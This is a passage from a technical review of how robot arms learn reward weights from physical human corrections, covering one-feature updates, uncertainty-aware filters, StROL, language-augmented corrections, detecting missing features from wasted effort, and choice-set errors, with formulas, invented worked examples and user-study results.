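Bajcsy and others proposed a fix in 2018, in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. They start from the point that real users do not give optimal corrections, according to the abstract reprinted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). The 2021 paper by Losey and colleagues gives the full derivation. It assumes that the person means to change only one feature at any moment, and that the robot has to work out which.

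Write ΔΦ for the observed change in the feature totals, Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R). If the person wanted to change only weight i and corrected the arm perfectly, ΔΦ should point the same way as

J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_R)/∂θ̂_i

This is the change in the feature totals of the robot's best path when weight i changes slightly. Real corrections only roughly follow that direction, so the likelihood that the person meant feature i is

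P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i·ΔΦ|)

The absolute value is there because the person may want the weight to go up or down. The robot picks the i with the highest likelihood.

To compute J_i, the robot must work out how the best path changes with each weight, which is too slow to do during a push. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mostly changes its own feature, and replace J_i with a list that has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The robot then finds the feature that changed most, updates that feature's weight as before, and leaves the other weights unchanged.

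The table compares the two rules using invented numbers. The features are the cup's closeness to the table and its tilt, the robot starts with weights of 0 and −0.5 on them, and α is 0.5.

| Correction | Change in closeness | Change in tilt | New weights, all updated | New weights, one updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the cup, tips it a little by accident | +0.6 | +0.3 | 0.30, −0.35 | 0.30, −0.50 |
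| Lowers the cup, tips it a lot by accident | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0.15, −0.30 | 0, −0.30 |
| Lowers and straightens the cup on purpose | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0.30, −0.70 | 0.30, −0.50 |

In the first row, the one-feature rule works as its designers intended. In the second, the accidental change is bigger than the intended one, so the robot learns only from the accident. In the third, the person meant to change both features, but the robot ignores one of them because the rule assumes that each correction is about a single feature. The person can fix this by continuing to push, but not with a single quick shove. The rule chooses a feature again at every time step, so once the robot has replanned at the right height, tilt may be the largest remaining change.

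Under this rule, the robot also acts as though its choice were certain. In the first row, however, the likelihood formula gives a probability of only 0.57 that the person meant to change the height, assuming both features were equally likely beforehand. The choice depends on units too, because doubling the scale of the tilt feature would produce a tie. Losey and colleagues deal with this by scaling all features to the same sensitivity.

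### A biased simulated user and twelve real ones

Losey and colleagues first tested the one-feature rule on a simulated point robot carrying coffee across a plane. The simulated person wanted the coffee nearer the table and did not care how close it came to their own body. When this person corrected the robot perfectly, the rule gave the same results as updating all the weights. The researchers then added random noise and a bias, so that the person tended to pull the robot towards themselves while lowering it. On average, the person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps when it updated all its weights and 3.56 when it updated one. With all weights updating, the robot learned early on to stay near the person, who then had to spend effort correcting this. The test favoured the one-feature rule, because only one weight needed to change.

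In the user study, twelve people from the University of California, Berkeley, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, corrected the same seven-joint JACO2 arm as in the 2017 study. In the first task, the arm carried a cup too high. In the second, harder task, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Each participant did both tasks with both rules. The table shows the effect of updating one weight instead of all of them.

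| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Closer to ideal | Closer to ideal |
| Height on the final learned path | Further from ideal | Closer to ideal |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Interaction time and force | No significant difference | No significant difference |

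The researchers measured alignment by the dot product of the two sets of weights. The one-feature rule had a significant main effect on alignment (F(1,81) = 29.86, p < 0.0001), but the effect came from the second task, as the interaction with the number of wrong features confirms (F(1,81) = 13.07, p < 0.01). The rule also reduced updates in the wrong direction for both the cup weight (F(1,81) = 44.91) and the table weight (F(1,81) = 22.02). Participants rated the one-feature robot as better at learning what they meant (p = 0.031) and less likely to need undoing (p < 0.01), although they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it.

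The fall in wrong-way updates is limited evidence, because a robot that changes one weight per time step instead of two makes fewer updates of every kind. It would make fewer wrong ones even if it chose the feature at random. The final weights are better evidence. Oddly, by that measure, the rule that assumes people change one thing at a time did best when two things were wrong. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule helps more as the teaching gets more complicated. Another possible reason is that they told participants which rule the robot was using and how the rules differed. Someone who knows that the robot will learn one thing from each push can straighten the cup first and lower it afterwards, but people at home may not know this.

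The poorer height result in the first task (p < 0.001) fits the second row of the invented example. The one-feature robot learns nothing about height whenever a downward push tips the cup more than it lowers it. The two rules also led to similar regret overall on the path the arm followed during the task, so the benefit was mainly in what the robot had learned by the end.

### Protecting the weights the robot is sure of

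A robot with good reason to believe that the cup should stay upright shouldn't give that up after one clumsy push. The one-feature rule has no way of representing this, because it stores a single number for each weight. The Kalman filter in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* also stores a variance for each weight, along with the covariances between them, and uses these to decide how far each weight moves. If each weight affects only its own feature, the learning rate for weight i becomes

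P_i/(P_i + N)

where P_i is the robot's variance for that weight and N is the variance it expects from human error.

For the first push in the invented example, with N = 1 and variances of 1 for the height weight and 0.01 for the tilt weight, the learning rates are 0.5 and about 0.01. The height weight moves by 0.30, as before, and the tilt weight by only 0.003. The robot also keeps any slight evidence about tilt, which the one-feature rule discards. But if the robot is equally unsure of both weights, with a variance of 1 for each, both learning rates are 0.5 and the filter repeats the mistake of the all-weights rule. The filter then halves both variances, so the robot becomes more confident about a tilt weight that the update has just made worse. The filter assumes that human errors average zero, but the accidental tilt of the two-joint arm does not.

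The full filter uses all the derivatives J_i that the one-feature rule replaces with ones and zeros. The derivatives help when features are linked along the best path, for instance when avoiding a laptop also moves the arm away from a table. They do not help with an accidental tilt, because they describe how the robot would replan, not how its joints move when a person pushes the arm.

Losey and O'Malley's filter beat the plain update rule in simulations with two unknown weights and 48 arrangements of start position, laptop and table. A version of the filter that chose the arrangement expected to reduce its uncertainty most was especially useful when the robot started with little uncertainty about one weight (variance 0.01) and much more about the other (variance 1). The simulated users were biased in that they corrected only the worst waypoint of each path, but they always moved it towards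 where they wanted it. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about a person who tips the cup the wrong way each time they lower it.

### Training the update rule to expect slips

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, object that learning one weight at a time slows the robot down. They treat the update rule itself as something to design, and ask when an update brings the robot closer to the truth. Let e be the gap between the true weights and the robot's estimate, and let g be the change the rule proposes before multiplying by α. The squared error shrinks if

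α²‖g‖² − 2α(e·g) < 0

In other words, the step must point towards the true weights and not overshoot them by too much. Suppose the true weights in the invented example are 0.6 for closeness and −0.5 for tilt, so the squared error starts at 0.36. After the push that tips the cup a little, the error falls to 0.11 under the all-weights rule and 0.09 under the one-feature rule. After the push that tips the cup a lot, it falls to 0.24 under the all-weights rule but rises to 0.40 under the one-feature rule, so neither rule is safer for every slip.

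StROL adds a correction, computed by a small neural network, to the ordinary all-weights update. The robot can't check the condition during a task because it doesn't know the true weights, so the designers train the network beforehand on simulated people. These people's preferences come from a list of likely ones, and their pushes contain errors of an assumed kind. The training rewards corrections that satisfy the condition for as many of these people as possible. The network's output can never be larger than the original update, so a person can still influence what the robot learns.

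The next table gives average regret from a simulation in which 100 people taught a robot arm to reach one object and avoid another by correcting it over five time steps. The figures come from VT-Collab's *StROL RAL*, the code repository for the paper. Noise and bias are percentages of the largest possible action, and the designers assumed 25% noise and no bias when they trained StROL.

| Simulated people | All weights | One weight | StROL |
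|---|---|---|---|
| No noise or bias | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 25% noise | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 50% noise, 50% bias | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Preferences StROL did not expect | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The one-feature rule was clearly better than the all-weights rule only when people's errors were large and mostly in one direction. Otherwise it did about as well or slightly worse. These results support using it only on arms that are awkward to handle. StROL did far better than both rules when its expectations about preferences were right, but its advantage was not significant when they were wrong.

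Mehta and colleagues then had twelve people teach a seven-joint Franka arm to carry a cup past a pitcher, in three tasks with three or four features. With the one-feature rule, average regret was 4.90 and people spent 2.50 seconds correcting the arm. With StROL, average regret was 1.03 and people spent 1.38 seconds. Some participants gave up on the one-feature robot after a few corrections. A third robot, which ignored pushes that its features could not explain, had an average regret of 2.42. StROL had a large advantage because the designers had included the right preferences for two of the three tasks in its training. No robot used the plain all-weights rule, so the study cannot show whether the one-feature rule improved on it.

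The simulation most relevant to the tilting cup is a further one in the repository. The researchers gave StROL no information about likely preferences, but trained it on simulated people with a consistent 25% bias. When tested on people with that bias and added noise, it had lower regret than the other rules. Knowing the direction of people's errors can therefore be enough to improve learning. On the two-joint arm, the robot could calculate the accidental tilt from its own joints, by predicting how far a straight push would tip the cup and treating only the rest of the tilt as deliberate.

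### Asking for more than a push

The person could also say "lower". *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines each physical correction with whatever the person says while making it. One language model picks out the features the remark is about, and the robot gives every other weight a very small prior variance, so those weights barely change. This works like the Kalman filter with a small prior variance on the tilt weight, except that the person's words determine which weights get the small variance. A second language model estimates how far the relevant weights should change and how certain that estimate is.

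The researchers tested both the full method and its first step alone. The figures are normalised squared errors in the learned weights, from simulations of an arm avoiding a block and of a car avoiding a traffic cone beside a puddle.

| Method | Arm | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Push only, all weights updated | 0.102 | 0.594 |
| Push, with words selecting the features | 0.100 | 0.303 |
| Full QuickLAP | 0.044 | 0.076 |

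Selecting the right features halved the error for the car but made almost no difference for the arm. The second language model's estimate of how much to change accounted for nearly all of the improvement for the arm and a little under half of the improvement for the car. This is also a problem for the one-feature rule, because a robot that always guessed the right feature would still have to infer the size of the change from the push.

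In a study with 15 non-experts at a steering wheel, the full method learned more accurate weights than pushes alone (p = 0.040) or language alone (p = 0.015). Participants found it easier to understand but not significantly easier to use. Recording, transcribing and interpreting each remark took roughly three to six seconds, which is slow for a correction in the middle of a movement, although Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models to bring this below one second.

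In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) separate features that change together by having the person move the objects while the robot repeats the same motion. In one test, the robot was supposed to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. None of their models could learn this from corrections to the arm, because moving away from one object meant moving away from the other. When the laptop moved and the arm's path stayed the same, one of the models learned to avoid only the laptop. The researchers produced all the examples themselves and have not yet tried the method on users. The method would not help with a tilted cup, because tilt depends on how the robot holds the cup and stays the same wherever the person puts the laptop.

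## Correcting something the robot has no feature for

The robot with the tilting cup had a feature for everything the person cared about. A correction is harder to interpret when the robot has no feature for what the person wants to change. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup past someone who finds it too close and pushes the arm away from their body. The robot has a feature for the cup's height above the table but none for its distance from people. The push also lowers the arm a little, and the robot can measure only this change in height. It infers that the person wants the cup nearer the table, so it carries the cup low for the rest of the task without moving any further from the person.

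Suppose the push raises the cup's closeness to the table by 0.6, and α is 0.5. Under the 2017 rule, the weight on closeness rises by 0.30, as it would after a deliberate push downwards. Updating one weight at a time doesn't help, because of the robot's features, closeness still changed the most. More pushes don't help either. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who keeps turning a cup upright while the robot's only feature is distance from the table. Each push changes that distance by accident, so the robot keeps learning preferences about it that the person doesn't have, and its path starts to oscillate.

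Adding more features would make such cases rarer, but any model, whether hand-written or learned by a neural network, will leave out something that somebody cares about. The robot therefore also needs a way to detect when its features can't explain a push.

### Why uncertainty about the weights is no protection

Keeping a probability for every θ does not ensure that the robot stays unsure when the evidence is poor, because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so if every candidate explains the push badly, the one that explains it least badly still gains probability.

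In an invented example, a robot starts with two equally likely candidates, "wants the cup lower" and "content with its height". The person chooses one of 100 possible pushes, and it is mostly sideways. This push has a probability of 0.001 under the first candidate and 0.0001 under the second, both far below the 0.01 it would have if the person chose at random. The robot's belief in "wants the cup lower" still rises to 0.91, as it would if the two probabilities were 0.5 and 0.05. After three such pushes, it reaches 0.999.

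Bobu and colleagues avoid this by treating the rationality coefficient β as uncertain too. At β = 0, the person chooses at random, so a push provides no evidence about θ. Suppose the robot in the example starts with four equally likely hypotheses, pairing each candidate θ with β = 1 and β = 0. Its belief in "wants the cup lower" is only 0.52 after one push and returns to 0.50 after three, because random choice explains the pushes far better. The pushes mainly change the robot's belief about β, so it doesn't form a false belief about height.

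The robot may estimate a low β for someone who is choosing well but cares about something it has no feature for. Bobu and colleagues therefore call β situational confidence, meaning the robot's confidence that its features can explain what the person is doing in this situation.

For complete demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task, the researchers could compute the joint belief directly. They used a grid of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, with 1,500 sampled trajectories to approximate everything the person might have done. This is fast enough when the robot learns after the demonstration ends, but too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so they needed a shortcut for pushes.

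### Measuring wasted effort

The shortcut uses the effort penalty. Someone who wants only to lower the cup should press more or less straight down, since sideways force takes effort and doesn't change the cup's height. If a push contains a lot of force that the known features can't explain, the person was probably trying to change something else.

To turn this into a formula, Bobu and colleagues assume that the person first decides which feature values they want and then chooses a push that produces them. Consider all the pushes that would have given the same values of the known features as the real one. They all have the same task reward θ·Φ, so that term cancels from the Boltzmann formula, and with it every trace of the unknown θ. Only effort is left:

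P(u_H | Φ, β) = exp(−βλ‖u_H‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖ũ_H‖²) dũ_H

where the integral runs over the pushes with the same known feature values. Let u* be the smallest of them. The robot finds it with a standard optimiser, by minimising ‖u‖² on the condition that the bent path has the features it observed. Laplace's method then approximates the integral by a bell curve around u*. The curve gets narrower as β grows, and its volume shrinks in proportion to β^(−k/2), where k is the number of dimensions of the input (seven for an arm with seven joints). The logarithm of the probability is therefore

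(k/2) ln β − βλ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²) + constant

The first term favours a high β, because a precise person concentrates their probability on a small region around u*. The second penalises a high β if the actual push was far from the cheapest one. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The bracket is the wasted effort, the squared size of the push minus the squared size of the cheapest push that would have done the same job. (The 2018 paper prints the effort term with a plus sign, which would make harder pushes more likely. It reaches the same estimate, with λ left out, because a second sign is also reversed. The signs here follow the 2020 version.)

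Suppose a push has two components, down and sideways, and λ = 1. The robot's only feature is height, so u* is just the downward component.

| Push (down, sideways) | Cheapest equivalent | Wasted effort | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.5) | (3, 0) | 0.25 | 4 |
| (3, 4) | (3, 0) | 16 | 0.0625 |
| (6, 8) | (6, 0) | 64 | 0.016 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0) | 0.16 | 6.25 |

The estimate works as intended in the first two rows. Both pushes lower the cup equally, but the second has a β̂ 64 times smaller, which suggests that the person cared about something to the side. The estimate is less reliable in the last row, where the push has the highest β̂ of all even though it points in the same direction as the two above it and is just as likely to be about something other than height. This happens because the estimate depends on the absolute amount of wasted effort, and a light push can't waste much. A light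 push also changes the weights only slightly, so one such mistake does little harm, but a person who corrects the robot with many light pushes could still teach it something false.

A perfectly straight push wastes no effort, which makes β̂ infinite. Bobu and colleagues suggest a prior on β for cases where this matters. In this example, the pushes that lower the cup by the same amount form a line, not a plane, and integrating exactly along that line would give a smaller k and half the β̂ in the table. The extra factor of two comes from a soft constraint that the paper uses to simplify the integral. It is the same for every push in the example, so it makes no difference once the robot has learned which values of β̂ count as low.

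### From wasted effort to a smaller update

β̂ has no natural threshold, so the robot has to learn from examples what high and low values look like. The researchers introduce a variable E, which is 1 if the robot's features can explain the correction and 0 if they can't. They collect pushes for which they know E, because they told people what to correct, and they fit a chi-squared distribution to the values of β̂ in each group. When a new push arrives, Bayes' rule gives the probability p that E is 1. If a β̂ of 4 is nine times as common among explained pushes as among unexplained ones, and the robot starts with no opinion either way, p is 0.9. If a β̂ of 0.0625 is nine times as common among unexplained pushes, p is 0.1.

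The robot then uses the 2017 update with one extra factor, w:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + αw[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

w = p·exp(θ·ΔΦ) / (p·exp(θ·ΔΦ) + (1 − p)·G)

As before, ΔΦ is the change in the known features. G is the probability density of that change if the push had nothing to do with the known features. Bobu and colleagues model it as a bell curve centred on zero, (ν/π)^(m/2) exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²), where m is the number of features and ν sets how narrow the curve is. The θ inside w is the new estimate, so it appears on both sides of the update and the robot must solve for it numerically. The update reduces to the 2017 rule when p is 1, because w is then also 1, and the robot learns nothing from the push when p is 0.

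The full update would be 0.30 with ν = 1 and the numbers from the start of this section (a change of 0.6, α = 0.5, a starting weight of 0). An explained push with p = 0.9 moves the weight by 0.29, and the sideways push with p = 0.1 moves it by 0.07.

That second figure is more than a tenth of 0.30 because w also depends on the size of the change. This can cause large errors. If the sideways push had changed closeness to the table by 3 instead of 0.6, G would be almost zero, w would be above 0.99, and the robot would make nearly the full update despite the wasted effort. The bell curve gives large accidental changes almost no probability, so the robot treats any large change as deliberate. A smaller ν widens the curve but also lowers it, and Bobu and colleagues point out that the test stops working if ν is very small or very large. They set ν by hand, using the example pushes.

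People often change several known features by accident, as with the tilting cup, so in practice the robot estimates β̂ and fits distributions separately for each feature.

### Two studies of corrections

The example pushes came from twelve people who corrected a JACO2 arm carrying a cup. The researchers asked them to adjust its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup, and to push only once per run. The arm learned nothing during this study and sprang back after each push. Afterwards the researchers calculated β̂ for each push under different sets of features that the robot might have known about. The same push could count as explained under one set and unexplained under another, which let the researchers separate the effect of the feature set from differences between people.

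Explained pushes had a significantly higher β̂ than unexplained ones (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The β̂ values for unexplained pushes clustered near zero, while those for explained pushes spread over a wide range. Unexplained pushes also changed the known features appreciably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false from them.

The difference is real but small compared with the variation between pushes. An F of 9.91 on 521 degrees of freedom means that whether a push was explained accounts for only about 2% of the analyzed variation in β̂. Some of the rest is harmless, since it makes little difference whether an explained push has a β̂ of 5 or 50. But many explained pushes must have had low values, and the robot will learn too little from those.

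Another twelve people then corrected the arm while it was learning. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. The two-by-two study compared the ordinary update with the one that estimates β, both on corrections that the robot's features could explain and on corrections they couldn't. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. When it lacked the feature, participants were also asked to correct any unwanted changes the robot made along the way. As in the 2017 study, the researchers showed everyone the original path and the desired one beforehand.

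| Measure | Explained corrections | Unexplained corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights travelled while learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Bobu and colleagues measured regret as the gap between the features of the robot's path and those of the desired one. The second row measures how much the weights wandered, since weights that swing back and forth travel further than weights that move straight to their final values.

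The p-value of 0.9991 means that the two robots had almost the same average regret on explained corrections, although twelve people are too few to rule out a small loss. The lack of a visible loss is a little surprising, given how much β̂ varied in the first study. One reason may be that people push more than once, so they can repeat a correction that the robot partly ignored. The conditions were also favourable because the calibration used the same arm and kinds of correction.

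In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β. The paper gives F(1,7) = 9.15 and p = 0.0046, but that F would give a p-value of about 0.02. The result is significant either way. Participants did not find that the robot understood them better (p = 0.46) or completed the task better (p = 0.348). This makes sense, because a robot that ignores an unexplained push avoids a mistake but still doesn't do what the person asked, so the cup stays too close to them.

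### When a known feature explains the push by coincidence

The robot can detect a missing feature from wasted effort only if the features it has don't explain all of the person's effort. Suppose the robot in the earlier table also has a feature for distance from a laptop, and the laptop is beside the person. Pushing the cup sideways, away from the person, also moves it away from the laptop. No push smaller than (3, 4) would produce the same height and the same distance from the laptop, so the wasted effort is zero. The robot becomes confident that the person wants to protect the laptop.

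In two dimensions, two independent features can explain every possible push. An arm with seven joints allows more pushes that the features can't explain, but each feature on the list reduces that set. Testing one feature at a time avoids this problem, but it can make a push look wasteful when the person deliberately changed two features. For example, the push (3, 4) gives β̂ = 0.0625 when the robot tests it as a correction of height and β̂ = 0.11 when the robot tests it as a correction of distance from the laptop.

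Bobu and colleagues found the same kind of coincidence in their demonstration data. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When they asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, the robot's belief stayed spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β, which is the right response to a feature it doesn't have.

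They then repeated the second request from a different starting position. Some people's routes away from their bodies now also kept clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Others took the shortest route that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, which left the robot with low confidence. From all twelve together, the robot favoured the explanation that people wanted to avoid the laptop, but with less confidence than when they had actually been avoiding it.

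More data helps if it is varied, because a wrong explanation can fit one demonstration perfectly but will rarely fit a dozen from different positions. A coincidental fit is hardest to detect when a robot corrects its course mid-movement, because it has only a push or two to learn from, usually from one person sitting in one place. The problem also grows with the number of features on the robot's list, since each one adds another possible explanation for a push.

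### Awkward pushes, and pushes from other people

The opposite error is to dismiss a correction that the robot could have understood. The least-effort push u* is the one with the smallest torque at the robot's joints, which isn't necessarily the easiest push for a particular person to make. Someone in a wheelchair beside the arm may be unable to reach above it, so to lower the cup they hook their fingers over the arm and pull down and towards themselves. If that push is (3, 4), the robot calculates a β̂ of 0.0625 and treats the push as being about something else. With the numbers used above, this person's push moves the weight by 0.07 instead of 0.30, so they have to push more than four times to teach what someone standing over the arm teaches in one. A missing feature and a wrong model of how people choose both produce effort that the robot can't account for, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge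 that their method cannot distinguish between them.

Their demonstrations include a similar false alarm. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, the mathematically best path dropped straight to the tabletop and then ran along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looks more natural. One such demonstration left the robot unsure of the correct weights, although it had exactly the right feature. All twelve demonstrations together were enough to identify them.

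A wrong λ rescales every β̂ by the same factor, so calibrating with the same λ cancels the error, but calibration doesn't correct for differences between people. Someone who pushes half as hard as the calibration group in every direction wastes a quarter as much effort, so their β̂ is four times as high. Their version of the sideways push, (1.5, 2), has a β̂ of 0.25 instead of 0.0625, and the robot is more likely to learn something false from it. Someone twice as strong who presses down carefully, with (6, 1), has a β̂ of 1 where the calibration group would have had 4, and the robot may ignore the correction. The online participants were 18 to 30 years old and came from a university community, so the study doesn't show whether one calibration would also work for other groups, such as older people.

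A possible remedy is to use the share of the effort that was necessary, ‖u*‖²/‖u_H‖². This share doesn't depend on the strength of the push: it is 0.36 for (3, 4), (1.5, 2) and (0.3, 0.4), and 0.97 for (3, 0.5) and (6, 1). It would also detect the gentle sideways nudge that is missed in the table. But it doesn't follow from the Boltzmann model, in which the absolute difference in effort determines how likely a push is. It also doesn't help the person who has to pull the arm at an angle.

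### Teaching the robot what it lacks

Once the robot detects that a feature may be missing, it can ask the person to teach that feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) propose this in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL). A longer version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), uses wasted effort as the trigger. If β̂ for a push falls below a threshold, the robot pauses the update and asks for help.

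The person helps by providing feature traces. To teach the robot about distance from their body, they place the arm right beside them, where the problem is worst, and then move it away until they are comfortable. They repeat this from several heights and in several directions. They don't have to give any numerical values. The robot assumes only that the feature decreases along each trace and, by default, that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one.

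A small neural network φ then learns to reproduce this ordering. For two arm positions s and s′ on the same trace, the model gives the probability that s has more of the feature as

e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

which is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to a choice between two positions. Training raises this probability whenever s comes earlier in the trace, and pushes it towards one half when s and s′ are both starting points or both end points. A trace of 31 positions contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces supply more than 4,600 comparisons for a few minutes' work.

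The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0 and returns to the push that it couldn't explain. ΔΦ now includes distance from the person. The robot updates only the new feature's weight, so the cup moves away from the person and the accidental change in height doesn't affect the weight on height.

Bobu and colleagues first tested this with traces from an expert on the JACO2 arm. The robot needed only about four traces each to learn distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but many more to learn a feature for passing between two objects. They then compared FERL with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations, in three tasks where one feature was missing. FERL's rewards were closer to the true one (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001), and the paths it planned were better by the true reward (p = 0.0001). The comparison did not favor FERL in the amount of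 data, since the demonstrations contained more positions than the traces did. FERL has an advantage because a person giving a trace teaches one feature at a time, instead of showing everything they care about at once, as in a demonstration.

Twelve newcomers also taught three features, with ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating. Their features were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096). Rewards built on these features also beat those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001), although an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights. All twelve had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed a robot away may have trouble saying what bothered them. Bobu and colleagues give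 comfort as an example of something people might want but not know how to demonstrate.

A trace can be ambiguous in the same way as a push, because moving the arm away from a person also changes its posture and its distance from everything else in the room. When the researchers trained the network on positions and rotations together, it picked up accidental correlations between them, so they had to use one or the other. Ngui and colleagues, who built on FERL with a method that moves the objects instead of the arm, wanted the arm to avoid a laptop while carrying an open cup but not a closed one. FERL learned the same feature for both cups, since its inputs contain the positions of objects but not whether a cup is open. Two networks that did receive this information had almost no error on the closed cup, but they required extra traces made with that cup to teach the robot that nothing mattered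 in that case.

All this makes a false alarm more burdensome for the person. If the robot wrongly ignores an awkward two-second push, the person has to push again, but if it responds by asking for ten traces, the person has to spend much longer teaching it a feature it already has.

### Asking about features already on the list

Recent work, including *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has concentrated on a neighbouring problem, in which the robot has the feature but the person's teaching revealed little about it. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let the distance from the laptop vary. From the demonstrations alone, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop (a weight near 0) or wasn't paying attention to it (a β near 0 for that feature), because only the product of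 the weight and β affects what the person does.

Their robot uses this variation to infer which features people neglected. A feature has similar values in every demonstration if people control it carefully, and varies widely if they neglect it. The researchers simulate demonstrations with and without attention to each feature to estimate the expected variation, again fit chi-squared distributions, and pick the set of neglected features that best matches the data. The robot then names those features, in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives a high β to the features it named and a low one to the rest, and does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

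Twelve people tried this on a Franka arm. They gave extra demonstrations after hearing the explanation, after watching the robot perform the task badly, or with no guidance. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, the learned reward improved by 0.021 with the explanation, but got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001).

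Most of this benefit came from the weighting. Without it, demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation mattered mainly because it justified the robot's assumption about what people had been attending to. Most people reported concentrating on the feature that the robot had named, whereas those who had watched the robot often misjudged what was wrong. The explanation didn't reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify that feature itself.

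Later in the year, Merker and colleagues published a less tiring method, in which people compare two trajectories instead of demonstrating again. Participants rated its physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, against 31.7 for a separate group who had given demonstrations. In simulations with one neglected feature, however, the robot's performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. People who attend only to distance from the laptop give no information about how to balance that distance against everything else.

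Neither method would have helped the robot at the start of this section, because both need a list that already contains the right feature. Language models may make such lists easier to write, and any sensible list for a robot that carries hot coffee would include distance from people. Merker and colleagues use a language model to then shorten the list by removing features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. This keeps the robot from asking about the fork and the fruit bowl. It would also remove a feature that matters to only one person, such as whether the arm's shadow falls on the page they are reading. When that person pushes the arm away, their wasted effort is still the robot's only evidence that a feature is missing.

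## Misjudging what else the person could have done

A robot can have every feature it needs and the right values of λ and β, and still misread a push because it is wrong about what else the person could have done. It observes the push but has to guess the alternatives, and each alternative affects what it infers because the choice set determines the normaliser.

### A push from the far side of the arm

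Suppose someone is sitting beside a robot arm that carries a cup. They can press the arm down, but they can't reach its far side to pull it nearer. The robot gives equal probability to two hypotheses: the person wants the cup lower and nearer, or they only want it lower. The table shows invented values with the effort already subtracted.

| Option | Wants it lower and nearer | Only wants it lower |
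|---|---|---|
| Leave the arm alone | 0 | 0 |
| Press down | 1 | 1 |
| Pull from the far side | 3 | −1 |

At β = 1, a person who can only press down or leave the arm alone will press with probability 0.73 under either hypothesis, so a press should leave the robot's belief in "nearer" at 0.5. But if the robot assumes the person could also have pulled, the press has a probability of 0.11 under "nearer" and 0.67 under the other hypothesis. The belief then drops to 0.15, because the robot treats the absence of a pull as evidence that the person doesn't want the cup nearer. After three presses it is about 0.005.

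A push that is out of reach is the same as one that takes infinite effort, because neither adds anything to the normaliser. So the robot could avoid most of this error with a rough effort penalty for reaching around the arm. Subtracting another 5 from both values of the pull keeps the belief at 0.49.

If the robot instead leaves out a pull that the person could have made, its belief stays at 0.5 when it should have fallen to 0.15, so it learns too little but doesn't learn anything false.

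The 2017 update rule avoids the false inference by accident. It omits the part of the normaliser that depends on the weights, so a straight press, which doesn't change the cup's distance from the person, doesn't change the weight on that distance either. But the weight also stays the same when the pull really was available and the straight press is therefore evidence. Li and Canberk's method compares each push with the best correction under each objective, so it makes the false inference, which here would lower the belief to about 0.12.

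A robot could also infer the person's reach. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) does this for pairs of robots that carry an object together, where one robot has physical limits unknown to its future helper. An action that the limited robot didn't take may have been impossible or just unnecessary, so the method uses both robots' actions to infer the limits. If the robot in the cup example starts with a probability of 0.5 that the person can reach the far side, its belief in "nearer" falls to 0.38 after one press and only to 0.36 after three, by which time it is 73% sure that the pull was out of reach.

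### A set of choices and a mapping to behaviour

Choice sets matter for every kind of feedback, not only pushes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe feedback in general as a noisy choice from a set C. A mapping ψ, which they call the grounding function, turns each option into robot behaviour, because the reward applies only to behaviour. If each option c leads to a single trajectory, its probability is

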